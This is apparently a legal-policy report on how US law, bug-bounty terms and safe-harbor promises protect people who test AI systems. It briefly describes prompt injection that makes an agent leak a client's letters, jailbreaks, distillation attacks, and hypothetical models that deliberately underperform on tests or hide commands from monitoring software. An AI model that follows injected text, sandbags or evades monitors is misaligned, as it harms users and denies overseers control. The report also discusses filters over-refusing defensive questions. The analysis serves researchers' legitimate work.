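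Suppose a lab buys an office phone system with encrypted software. Its engineers extract the software, have an agent break the encryption, and ask a model to look for vulnerabilities. The exemption should cover the decryption, because the lab bought the device and is looking for security flaws. But if the lab is also measuring how well its model hacks, perhaps for a safety report or a product launch, the manufacturer could argue that the lab did not act "solely" for security research. The lab would answer that it broke the encryption to find flaws and scored the model afterwards. This answer is much more convincing if the lab reported the flaws to the manufacturer.

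The exemption excuses only the circumvention, not any copying that follows. An independent researcher who uploads decrypted code to a hosted model puts a copy on the AI provider's servers and would have to defend that copy as fair use, the general defense for certain unlicensed uses. Appeals courts have accepted that defense for reverse engineering since 1992, though in cases about making compatible products. If the provider keeps the code and trains on it, the manufacturer could also argue that the researcher broke the exemption's condition against facilitating infringement. Running a model locally, or using a provider that deletes uploads, reduces both risks.

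Anthropic tests closed-source software only with authorization, which is stricter than Section 1201 requires for a product that a lab has bought. This practice also addresses the license, which the exemption does not.

### The next rulemaking and long projects

The current exemptions last until October 2027, and the next rulemaking has already begun. The U.S. Copyright Office took petitions until August 24, 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On October 28, it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one. The security research exemption is among those to be recommended, so it will probably run until October 2030.

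The Office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. The first comments are due December 7, 2026, and opponents' comments are due February 22, 2027. The Office's summary names only the class for software repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. If nobody did by the August deadline, researchers would ordinarily have to wait until 2030 for one, six years after the first refusal. Even a successful petition takes a long time compared with the pace of AI development. Someone who discovered a new obstacle in September 2026 has missed this round, and the models they wanted to study will be long out of date by the next.

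For ordinary security research, the three-year cycle is more of a nuisance than a serious threat. The Office has renewed the exemption every time since 2015, and a short form is usually enough. Specter (2026), in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, argues for renewing it for voting machines, phones and routers in about a page. Work done while an exemption is in force stays lawful even if the exemption later lapses. But a five-year study of voting machines spans at least one renewal, and the researchers may need to break the lock again after each software update, so losing the exemption in year three could end the study.

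The exemption for repairing medical devices shows how that might happen. The Office granted it in 2021 and renewed it in 2024 (Kerwin, 2026, *US Copyright Office now accepting petitions for DMCA exemptions*). It survived a court challenge in September 2026. Eight weeks later, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the Office had taken it off the quick renewal track after the manufacturer Philips and the trade group AdvaMed objected. Its supporters now have to prove their case again from the beginning. Security researchers could end up in the same position if a software company objected to their exemption with enough evidence.

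Congress may also change who runs the process. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee. The EFF warns in a post on Techdirt that this would make the Office more political.

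## Promises by AI companies not to punish researchers

When the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research in 2024, it attributed researchers' difficulties mostly to the companies that run the models. Those companies can remove some of these difficulties without action by Congress or a court, by promising in writing not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.

### The 2024 proposal and its follow-up

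In March 2024, Longpre and 22 coauthors asked AI developers for both promises. Some of them had a personal stake. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended the account of one coauthor, the artist Reid Southen, without warning or giving a reason, while he was testing whether its image generator copied existing work.

The group compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms for popular models generally banned jailbreaking and similar tests, and allowed the company to close an account without explanation. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to offer any appeal. Companies' promises not to sue mostly covered research on traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's knowing copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You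 and collect that money from You." After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its own promise to include "academic model safety research".

Longpre and colleagues also report that this uncertainty leads some researchers to share findings only with close contacts, or to test text when images would be more revealing. Much of the testing focuses on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run without risking the loss of an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who chose to do the work anyway, so it doesn't show how many others were deterred completely.

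Under the legal safe harbor, the company would promise not to sue, treat the testing as authorized, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts to avoid penalizing researchers' accounts, and it would hear appeals and reopen accounts that it closed by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results may hurt the company. Researchers need the technical safe harbor because a ban can end all their other work on the same model, whereas a criminal can often move to another account.

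In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. Owen, the student whose chatbot showed him a stranger's tax return, would have broken these rules by sending the second prompt, so even an honest person can easily lose this protection within a minute or two.

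In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, and would let researchers justify their conduct in court instead. A company embarrassed by a report has a reason to find fault with the researcher who wrote it, and researchers planning a test can't predict what the company will decide. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its rules. A court might also stop a company from using its discretion dishonestly, but a researcher could find that out only in a lawsuit.

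*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group led by Longpre, proposes a standard report for AI flaws, with shared rules for testers. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and for a central body to pass reports on to everyone affected. At present, a researcher who finds a prompt that works on several companies' models has to write to each company separately, and any of them might object to the test even if another has promised not to punish the researcher.

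### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, co-wrote the 2025 paper. In January 2026, HackerOne released its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. The statement is less than a page long, and most of its clauses address a particular legal risk.

**Authorization.** The company declares that it considers good-faith AI research "authorized activity". This gives the tester the permission that anti-hacking law requires.

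HackerOne adapted the Justice Department's definition of good faith but dropped the word "solely", so researchers with mixed motives can qualify more easily. Its version also covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias or dangerous advice. The researcher must still use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or "those who use" it. That phrase fits a chatbot better than a hiring model, where the employer is the user and the people who need protection are the applicants. A bias auditor would have to argue that making the model fairer also makes it safer.

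The main promises cover research on systems the company owns or controls, if the researcher reports the findings to the company while the program is active. Someone who publishes a critical study without first sending it to the company doesn't clearly qualify.

Under HackerOne's wording, the company exempts the research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". This removes the usual ground for closing a tester's account, which is breaking those terms. But the company doesn't promise to keep the account open or to restore it if an automated filter shuts it down. The wording therefore provides most of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but only a little of the technical one.

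The company promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. This covers the company's own claims under Section 1201.

If a third party takes legal action against a researcher, the company will confirm that the researcher acted in good faith, provided that the researcher asks and the company has the information. This confirmation could be valuable, but it doesn't cover the cost of a lawyer.

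**Exclusions.** Under the statement, conduct that may fall outside good faith includes withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying or reverse engineering a system to build a competing product. The last example could cause trouble for employees of a rival lab, who may have both safety and commercial reasons to study a competitor's model.

The statement doesn't specify who judges good faith. HackerOne sides with researchers in separate guidance, which states that the company shouldn't decide alone, that both parties should look to common practice if they disagree, and that nobody should withdraw protection retroactively. A company that adopted only the statement could argue that it never agreed to this guidance.

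It is also unclear how many companies have adopted it. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers have to choose the AI version, which adds a badge to their program page. In its launch announcement, HackerOne (2026) quoted its own executives and named no adopters. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bug bounty from May 2026 is blank for both safe harbors. The record for Anthropic's earlier program, now closed, lists the older one. OpenAI runs its bounties through Bugcrowd, a competing platform, so to adopt the AI version it would have to copy the wording into its own rules. Johnson asked both labs for comment when the framework came out, and neither replied in time for his article.

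### What six developers promise

The table compares the published terms of six developers. They date from different years, and the older entries may no longer be current.

| Company and date of terms | Scope | AI flaws covered | Promise not to sue | Account protection | Publishing findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2026 | Security and safety bounties | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, some leaks; jailbreaks only in private programs | Yes, including some academic safety research | An appeals process | After OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days |
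| Anthropic, May 2026 | Infrastructure and code | No model behavior, though it accepts jailbreak reports by email | Yes, if Anthropic finds good faith | None stated | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Google, 2024 and 2025 | Security bounties, including one for AI products | Attacks that make a model leak data or act against its user; no jailbreaks | None in 2024 | None in 2024 | After reasonable notice to Google |
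| Microsoft, 2025 | Products in its bounty programs, including Copilot | Security flaws, such as prompt attacks that harm other users | Yes, for good-faith violations of the bounty rules | Waives conflicting site rules | After Microsoft fixes the flaw |
| Meta, 2024 | Security research | Security and privacy flaws | Yes, if Meta finds good faith | None in 2024 | After reasonable time for a fix |
| xAI, January 2025 | General rules for users | None; users may not bypass safeguards without xAI's approval | None in those rules | None in those rules | None in those rules |

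OpenAI accepts the widest range of AI flaws. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as hidden text on a web page that makes someone's AI agent hand over private information (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI also invites reports about ways to evade account bans, although demonstrating one almost always requires evading a ban. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program mostly follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty and pays up to $7,500. The security bounty already had the confidentiality rule shown in the table when it launched (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI makes no separate promise on its general disclosure page and refers researchers to the bounty rules, so anyone who reports a flaw by another route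 should check those rules first.

Anthropic's promise is narrower. It requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws "at all times", but people mostly want a safe harbor because they aren't sure whether a test is legal. On a strict reading, the promise doesn't cover a test that turns out to be illegal. Anthropic would probably not read it that way, but it has kept the right to decide. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 also excludes adversarial testing of its models, yet invites reports of jailbreaks. Anthropic would look foolish if it sued someone for sending in a jailbreak after asking for them, but the invitation isn't a waiver and doesn't protect researchers from having their accounts suspended.

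OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks in private programs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* offered $25,000 in 2025 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Researchers joined by invitation or application, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased system, starting with researchers from an earlier program. Secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, but less sense for a finding that a model flatters users or gives worse medical advice to women. None of these programs would protect someone who wanted to publish a finding of the second kind.

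### What a company cannot promise

A company can give up only its own claims. State and federal prosecutors may bring charges even if the company objects, although the wording of its promise can affect their chances of winning. Unauthorized access is hard to prove if the system's owner publicly authorized the test, as companies that adopt HackerOne's statement do. Anthropic's promise not to pursue legal action is less helpful, because a company can decline to sue over access it never authorized. Neither wording helps when the output itself is illegal, as with child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues asked governments to deal with that problem, probably by statute.

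Other companies can also sue. This matters more now that AI agents work inside other firms' products. Suppose a tester hides instructions in a shared calendar to see whether an AI agent will follow them and leak the owner's appointments. OpenAI may welcome the report, but the calendar company has made no promise to the tester. OpenAI requires people who test its products' connections to third-party tools to follow those tools' terms. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gives slightly more protection to people who report flaws in its products. It may share the substance of a report with an affected third party, but only after that party has committed not to take legal action against the researcher.

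Users whose data a researcher sees have their own rights. If Owen's chatbot company had adopted HackerOne's statement and forgiven the second prompt, the customer whose bank statement he saw could still have brought a privacy claim against him. The customer might well lose without evidence of harm, but Owen would have to respond to the claim. Authorization may also affect the company's duties to its customers. HackerOne suggests that authorization could help distinguish research from a data breach that some privacy laws require the company to report. That distinction would benefit the company, but customers might prefer to be told that someone had seen their data.

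### State AI laws and refusals of security work

Researchers who use AI to find flaws in other products also depend on which requests the model refuses. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026), disclose.io considered whether new state laws might make models refuse more often. The review covers ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large AI developers, which generally must publish a safety framework, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the bills regulates security researchers, creates an offense for them or protects them.

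The bills concern disasters far larger than anything a normal security test could cause. Michigan's proposal applies to risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's law and those modeled on it set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage. Disclose.io accepts that, read literally, the bills don't affect ordinary vulnerability research.

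The paper focuses on how companies will comply. A developer can't wait to see which request leads to a disaster, so it restricts the abilities that could contribute to one. Because it can't easily tell a tester's request for an exploit from a criminal's, a written duty to reduce cyberattack risk gives it one more reason to refuse both. The paper labels this last step an inference. The inference is plausible but hard to test, because labs were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills, and they have since released models that are much better at hacking. If refusals rise, the models' abilities may explain the increase better than the statutes do.

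The definitions in the bills could still affect which testing is covered. Michigan's bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which includes attacks by any human who uses a model for help. In California and the states that follow it, the definition covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight". That excludes a tester who directs each step, but it might include an AI agent that a hospital uses to probe its network overnight.

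Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. If the hospital agreed to the test, the agent's work is not a cyberattack in Connecticut, even if it crashes a server. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states, and it rightly separates authorized tests from attacks. Its practical effect may be small, because a developer can still refuse the request and can't tell from the prompt alone whether the hospital agreed.

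Disclose.io also wants each law to state that developers need not refuse good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. It acknowledges that the bills don't require refusals now, but this statement would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model helps with hacking. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, could make much of this irrelevant by blocking many of the duties that states impose on AI developers, and it doesn't protect researchers either.

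The federal government can also influence more directly what companies offer. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported in June that dozens of prominent security leaders thought the administration might weaken American cyber defenses. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, told Axios that the administration had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He was describing a fear about where policy would lead, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to offer help with such research to people they vet.

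### Malicious users and verified access

AI companies object that broader protection would lead malicious users to claim to be researchers, and prosecutors object to a statutory defense on similar grounds. This is a weak reason for refusing to waive lawsuits because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a company or court would apply the waiver afterwards, based on what the person actually did.

The objection to these promises is much stronger when they cover accounts and filters. If a model writes working attack code for a criminal, closing the account the next day doesn't take the code back. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access keys they hand out. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a go-between in this way for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues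 concede that this would work badly if companies chose only a few partners or excluded their critics. Their other suggestion is a proper appeals process. This would burden companies less because it gives nobody special access beforehand, but it would come too late for a researcher who needed the account that week.

Since early 2026 the two labs have offered their own vetting programs. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also released a model version that was less likely to refuse legitimate security work and could analyze compiled programs without their source code. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for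 a team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* adds that people who provide more proof that they are defenders can apply for higher levels of access.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved users exploit vulnerabilities and build attack tools, which have legitimate uses but are otherwise blocked by filters that check requests as they arrive. An ordinary application to the program won't unblock work that Anthropic treats as almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply, but individuals can get only "Defense" access, while organizations can also seek "Red Team" access. Anthropic generally keeps participants' data to watch for misuse. By default, the program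 covers only internal use, such as work on an organization's own code, and external use requires a separate application. This default may suit freelancers badly because they spend most of their time on other people's code.

One blocked request shows why people want such programs. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security publication, described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, how a worm that targeted Claude Code itself stole login tokens. The user wanted to know which files the worm searched and where it sent the results, which a defender would need to know to stop it. Anthropic's filter blocked the request and directed the user to the verification program. The question was plainly defensive, but one person's experience doesn't show how often the filter makes such errors.

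Verification helps with the problem the companies describe. Criminals take a greater risk when they have to show identification, and a provider that knows who its users are can refuse fewer requests. But verification also burdens honest people. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's program to the checks that banks run on their customers, in which unusual behavior draws extra scrutiny. Security research is unusual behavior almost by definition. Some researchers also have good reasons not to give a company their identity and a record of their unpublished findings, especially if they may later criticize that company. Disclose.io asks providers to publish what "vetted" means, so that independent researchers know how to qualify.

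These programs also solve only part of the access problem, because they are for people who use a model to study software. A researcher who joins one to test whether the model itself is biased or easy to jailbreak gets no general permission to break the company's rules and no promise that the company won't sue.

An identity check also cannot establish that a particular test is lawful. An employee of a respected security firm can pass it and then probe a bank that never hired the firm. A provider could ask for the target's written permission before each job. That would suit firms that work under contract, but a volunteer looking for flaws in open-source software on her own laptop doesn't need anyone's permission and so would have none to submit.

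## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applied to AI findings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can block lawsuits by anyone, whereas a company's promise not to sue covers only its own claims. The Act mainly blocks suits over sharing or receiving information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), Congress passed it after discussing with stakeholders what protection they needed to share what they knew about threats. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, credits the Act with giving companies the legal confidence to share intelligence they would otherwise have withheld.

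Congress wrote the Act with malware and break-ins in mind, so how much it helps someone with an AI finding depends on how well the finding fits the Act's 2015 definitions.

### The definitions

The Act protects the sharing of two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

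- a security vulnerability
- a way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious probing of a system for weaknesses
- malicious remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

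A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, such as a firewall rule or a program that spots malicious traffic. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems without their consent, so the Act does not permit a victim to hack back.

A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A security control is a safeguard against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. The password on a customer database qualifies, but a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people probably doesn't, because an insult doesn't expose data, alter it or take the system down.

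The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality, or integrity of an information system or its data. The definition excludes an action that "solely" violates a consumer product's terms of service or license. The definition of a security vulnerability has no such exclusion.

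The person sharing must also have a cybersecurity purpose, which means aiming to protect a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's nonbinding *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) uses the example of a hacked supplier. A researcher who names the supplier so that its customers can protect themselves has a cybersecurity purpose, but a competitor who names it to sell its own product does not. An AI lab that shares a flaw it found in another lab's model could likewise meet or fail this requirement, depending on its reason for sharing.

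### How to make a protected report

Suppose Dana, the freelance tester who found a flaw in her router, wants the Act's protection when she reports it. She has a description of the flaw, a short program that demonstrates the attack, and the customer list that the manufacturer's update server sent her.

Dana is eligible because the U.S. Code defines a "private entity" to include any person. She may share with companies, other individuals, state and local governments, and federal agencies. The Act also covers foreign companies but not foreign governments, so a lab that sends a finding to Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the British government, gets no protection from the Act, though the sharing may still be lawful.

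Her description and her program both qualify as indicators, but the customer list does not. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires her to review an indicator before sharing it, or use software to do so, and to remove anything she knows to be personal information not directly related to a threat. She can report that the server exposes customers' names, but she should remove the names themselves. If she knowingly leaves them in, she loses all of the Act's protection for that report.

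A report can include personal information that is part of the threat, which in a phishing email usually means the sender's address but not the recipients' names. The two departments also warn against sending material in bulk, such as the whole contents of a hacked computer or unsorted network logs, because much of it won't be an indicator. By the same reasoning, a lab can share the chat in which a user built an attack, but probably not everything that user typed that month.

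Dana must also protect the indicator from unauthorized access, and whoever receives it must respect any lawful limits she puts on its use. These conditions suit a private report to the manufacturer but are hard to reconcile with a blog post that anyone can read. The Act may therefore not protect her when she publishes 90 days later, and a lawsuit is more likely at that point.

A researcher can report to the manufacturer by any route. If she also tells the federal government, her immunity from lawsuits depends on the channel. The U.S. Code makes the Department of Homeland Security the main recipient, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, accepts reports through an automated feed, a web form or email. She doesn't need to mention the Act. The channel requirement has two exceptions. A person can discuss a previously shared indicator with other agencies, and a regulated company can talk to its federal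 regulator about a threat.

If Dana went to the FBI first, she would not have immunity from suit for that report, even if the FBI forwarded it to CISA within the hour. A lab would have the same problem if it reported first to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models but doesn't regulate the companies that make them. The lab could avoid this by emailing CISA first and then discussing the indicator with Commerce.

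The Act's treatment of one newer route is less clear. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes a federal clearinghouse that CISA recast in August as a service for sorting vulnerability reports and removing duplicates. The reports then go to VINCE, an existing platform run by CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. A report that reaches CISA by web form or email should qualify. One that goes directly to CERT/CC may count as sharing between private parties, which needs no special channel. The risk is that another agency receives the report first. Sending it to CISA beforehand is again the simplest precaution.

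### What the reporter gets

| Protection | Sharing with a private company | Sharing through CISA | Sharing with another federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to share despite conflicting laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity from lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Yes | Only under the two exceptions |
| No loss of legal privilege or trade secret protection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
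| Limits on regulators' use | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

The Act gives private entities strong immunity. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) bars any cause of action against them for sharing that follows the Act, and requires courts to dismiss such a case "promptly". A plaintiff can still argue that the information wasn't an indicator, or that the defendant knew it included a customer's name, and a court would have to settle that before dismissing the case.

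The privilege rule covers only sharing with the government. A lab whose lawyers have written an analysis of a security incident can give the indicators in it to CISA without waiving attorney-client privilege. If the lab gives the same analysis to a rival, a later plaintiff could still argue that the lab waived the privilege. The Act also gives this kind of sharing between companies a limited exemption from antitrust law.

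The limits on regulators are harder to interpret. The statute bars federal, state and local governments from using shared indicators to regulate "lawful activities", including through enforcement. The two departments take this to rule out enforcement actions based on the information. The text is narrower than their reading, since an enforcement action normally alleges unlawful conduct. But the Act separately gives federal agencies a closed list of permitted uses, which does not include ordinary consumer protection. A federal regulator would therefore have trouble using a lab's report as evidence in a consumer case, though it could bring the same case if it learned the facts from a customer. Regulators may, however, use indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules.

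The 2015 Act allows the government to use shared information to prosecute crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If a researcher explains to CISA how she got a customer list, a federal prosecutor may use her explanation in a hacking case against her. The 2015 Act makes it lawful for her to share the finding, but her protection from prosecution for the test itself still comes from the Justice Department's charging policy.

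### What the Act leaves unprotected

The Act lets private entities monitor and run defensive measures on their own systems, but they need written consent to do so on other people's systems. The cloud company in Dana's case can sue her for the request she sent to its machine, though not for telling the manufacturer about the flaw.

The Act's monitoring provision is useful to AI labs because courts must dismiss lawsuits over monitoring that follows the Act, and a lab that scans prompts on its own servers for signs of hacking is monitoring its own system. Scanning the same prompts for users seeking help with biological weapons doesn't have a cybersecurity purpose, so a lab would need a different defense for that.

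The Act doesn't protect a company from liability for failing to fix a flaw. It creates no duty to share, warn or act on a report, but its immunity covers only sharing and receiving information. If the manufacturer ignores Dana and a thief later uses the flaw, an injured customer can still sue for negligence under state law. Her report might be the best proof that the manufacturer knew. The departments point to a separate federal program for critical infrastructure information that bars the direct use of a submission in a civil suit without the submitter's consent. A company can share the same information under both the Act and this program if it meets the conditions of each.

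The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also provides that nothing in the Act supersedes a contract or terms of service, or abrogates trade secret and intellectual property rights. This sometimes conflicts with the immunity. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's bug bounty tells CISA about a finding before Anthropic gives written permission. The contract forbids the sharing, but the immunity seems to bar a lawsuit over it. The contract probably prevails, because the provision that preserves contracts governs how courts should read the rest of the Act. A similar conflict arises when a researcher gives a colleague a program that breaks a digital lock. The Act permits sharing a method of defeating a security control despite other laws, but a copyright owner could argue that the ban on circumvention tools is one of the rights the Act preserves.

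A report under the Act doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report an incident. A lab that has told CISA about a break-in must still file any report that California's SB 53 or a federal regulator requires.

### Six AI findings

The first verdict in this table follows closely from the departments' own examples. The other five are the author's interpretations of the statute. No court ruling supports them, and a judge could disagree.

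| Finding | Does the Act cover sharing it? |
|---|---|
| A model finds a vulnerability in a web server | Yes |
| Hidden text can hijack an AI agent | Yes, if the agent can reach protected data or systems |
| A jailbreak breaks the terms of service and nothing else | No |
| Someone is copying a model through its outputs | Uncertain |
| A model can help with biological weapons | No |
| A model deceives its overseers | Usually not |

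The departments' examples include a software publisher that shares a vulnerability in its own product and a researcher who shares a way into an industrial control system. The definition concerns the flaw, so it doesn't matter that a model found it. False alarms, which are likely among the findings that Anthropic sends out unchecked, are harder to fit under the Act. Read literally, the statutory list may not cover a report of a vulnerability that doesn't exist. The Act anticipates mistakes by requiring agencies to have procedures for telling people when something they shared turns out not to be an indicator, but it doesn't expressly extend immunity to those mistakes. A volunteer maintainer has little reason to sue over a false alarm sent in private, but a software company might sue if the lab had also warned the company's customers.

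Suppose a lawyer's AI agent opens an email containing invisible text that tells it to forward a client's letters to a stranger, and it does so. This is called prompt injection. The mailbox's access restrictions are a security control, and the agent's tendency to follow instructions in emails is a software attribute that helps a stranger get around them, so it is a security vulnerability under the Act. The clause about tricking a legitimate user also seems relevant, but Congress probably had people in mind, and a court might not accept that an agent is a "user". If the hidden text only makes the agent write its summary in rhyme, no security control has failed and the Act doesn't apply.

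A user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing a sexual story that its consumer terms forbid. This isn't a cybersecurity threat, because of the exclusion for consumer terms. That exclusion doesn't apply to vulnerabilities, but the jailbreak isn't a vulnerability either, because a filter on sexual content isn't a security control.

The word "solely" limits the exclusion. As the two departments note, many terms of service prohibit conduct that is also a cybersecurity threat, and that conduct still counts as a threat. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot reveal other customers' files is an example. A jailbreak that gets past a filter on hacking advice is a less clear case. That filter protects other people's computers rather than the chatbot, but the definition of a security control refers to "an information system" without specifying whose. Even if the Act covers such a report, it wouldn't stop the AI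 provider from suing over the test or closing the researcher's account.

In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. A lab that detects one may want to send other labs the prompts, account names and internet addresses involved. It could argue that the campaign attacks the confidentiality of information on its servers, because the answers together reveal abilities that took years to develop. The obvious reply is that the lab sold those answers to a customer who was allowed to see them, and that the customer only broke a rule against training competing models. If the customer used ordinary consumer accounts, the Act probably doesn't protect the sharing, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms. Business contracts may not count as consumer terms, but the lab would still have to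 show an effort to harm confidentiality.

The lab's argument is much stronger if the attackers used stolen passwords or extracted reasoning that the model normally hides from customers. Thousands of fake accounts help somewhat, though a court could treat account limits as business rules rather than security controls. A cautious lab could share only the evidence about stolen passwords.

A test showing that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus reveals a danger to people, not to an information system, so the result isn't a cyber threat indicator under the Act. The Act lets the government use indicators to respond to a specific threat of death, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction, but that provision covers only indicators agencies already have. A lab that shares the result therefore has to rely on contracts and the ordinary rules for confidential business information.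 The answer could change if someone stole the model, because the theft would be a security incident and the lab could argue that the model's biological abilities are part of the "potential harm".

Suppose a model deliberately does badly on a test so that its developers underestimate it. Safety researchers would want to know, but the deception doesn't by itself endanger anyone's data or systems. The case changes if the model runs on servers that hold customer records and learns to label its commands so that the lab's monitoring software ignores them. That behavior could help defeat the monitoring software, which is a security control. The Act's definition of a vulnerability doesn't require a human attacker, so the lab could probably share the method under the Act. If those details fill three pages of a 40-page study of deception, the Act might protect only those three pages.

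### Privacy objections from 2015

Congress passed the Act over the objections of privacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon called the Senate's version a surveillance bill by another name. Critics complained that companies could give customers' communications to the government without a warrant and that customers would be unable to sue. They also objected that the information would reach the military and intelligence agencies, and that police could use it for crimes unrelated to hacking. The Department of Homeland Security, which would receive the information, warned Senator Al Franken in a July 2015 letter that the bill could sweep away important privacy protections. Wyden proposed an amendment requiring companies to remove unnecessary personal information as far as feasible, but the Senate rejected it.

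Supporters replied that the Act concerned technical data. A Senate report that the two departments quote describes the information as attackers' techniques and malware, "not sensitive personal and business information". Sharing is also voluntary, and agencies must follow privacy guidelines. The Act made a civilian department the main recipient and barred the President from choosing the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, to run a second channel. This safeguard only partly addresses the objection, because the Defense Department still automatically receives what comes in through the civilian department's channel.

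The supporters' case is fairly convincing for malware and internet addresses. It is weaker for AI labs, whose evidence of an attack may be a conversation, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The departments advise particular care with messages written by users, but the law requires a lab to remove only the personal information it knows is there. If a lab filters 10,000 conversations and misses a patient's name, it keeps its immunity, and the patient may have nobody to sue. Wyden's stricter rule would suit chat logs better than the one Congress adopted, although it would also slow the reporting of attacks in progress.

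### Whether to update the definitions

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he accepts there is "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, giving distillation attacks as an example. He suggests first renewing the current text for a medium term, to give lawmakers time to work out what to add.

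This order seems sensible, because a lab that finds ordinary vulnerabilities needs the Act to stay in force more than it needs new wording. Labs now find a great many of these vulnerabilities. CNAS (2026) observed in May that advanced hacking abilities that used to require a government's resources are emerging from private AI labs.

House bill H.R. 5079 would add a definition of "artificial intelligence", according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act*. To make a distillation attack a cybersecurity threat, Congress would also have to change the definition of a threat, perhaps by adding the unauthorized copying of a model through its outputs. Labs could then warn each other with much less legal risk. But a start-up that had bought many answers for honest testing could lose access to several models at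 once, with little chance of suing the lab that named it.

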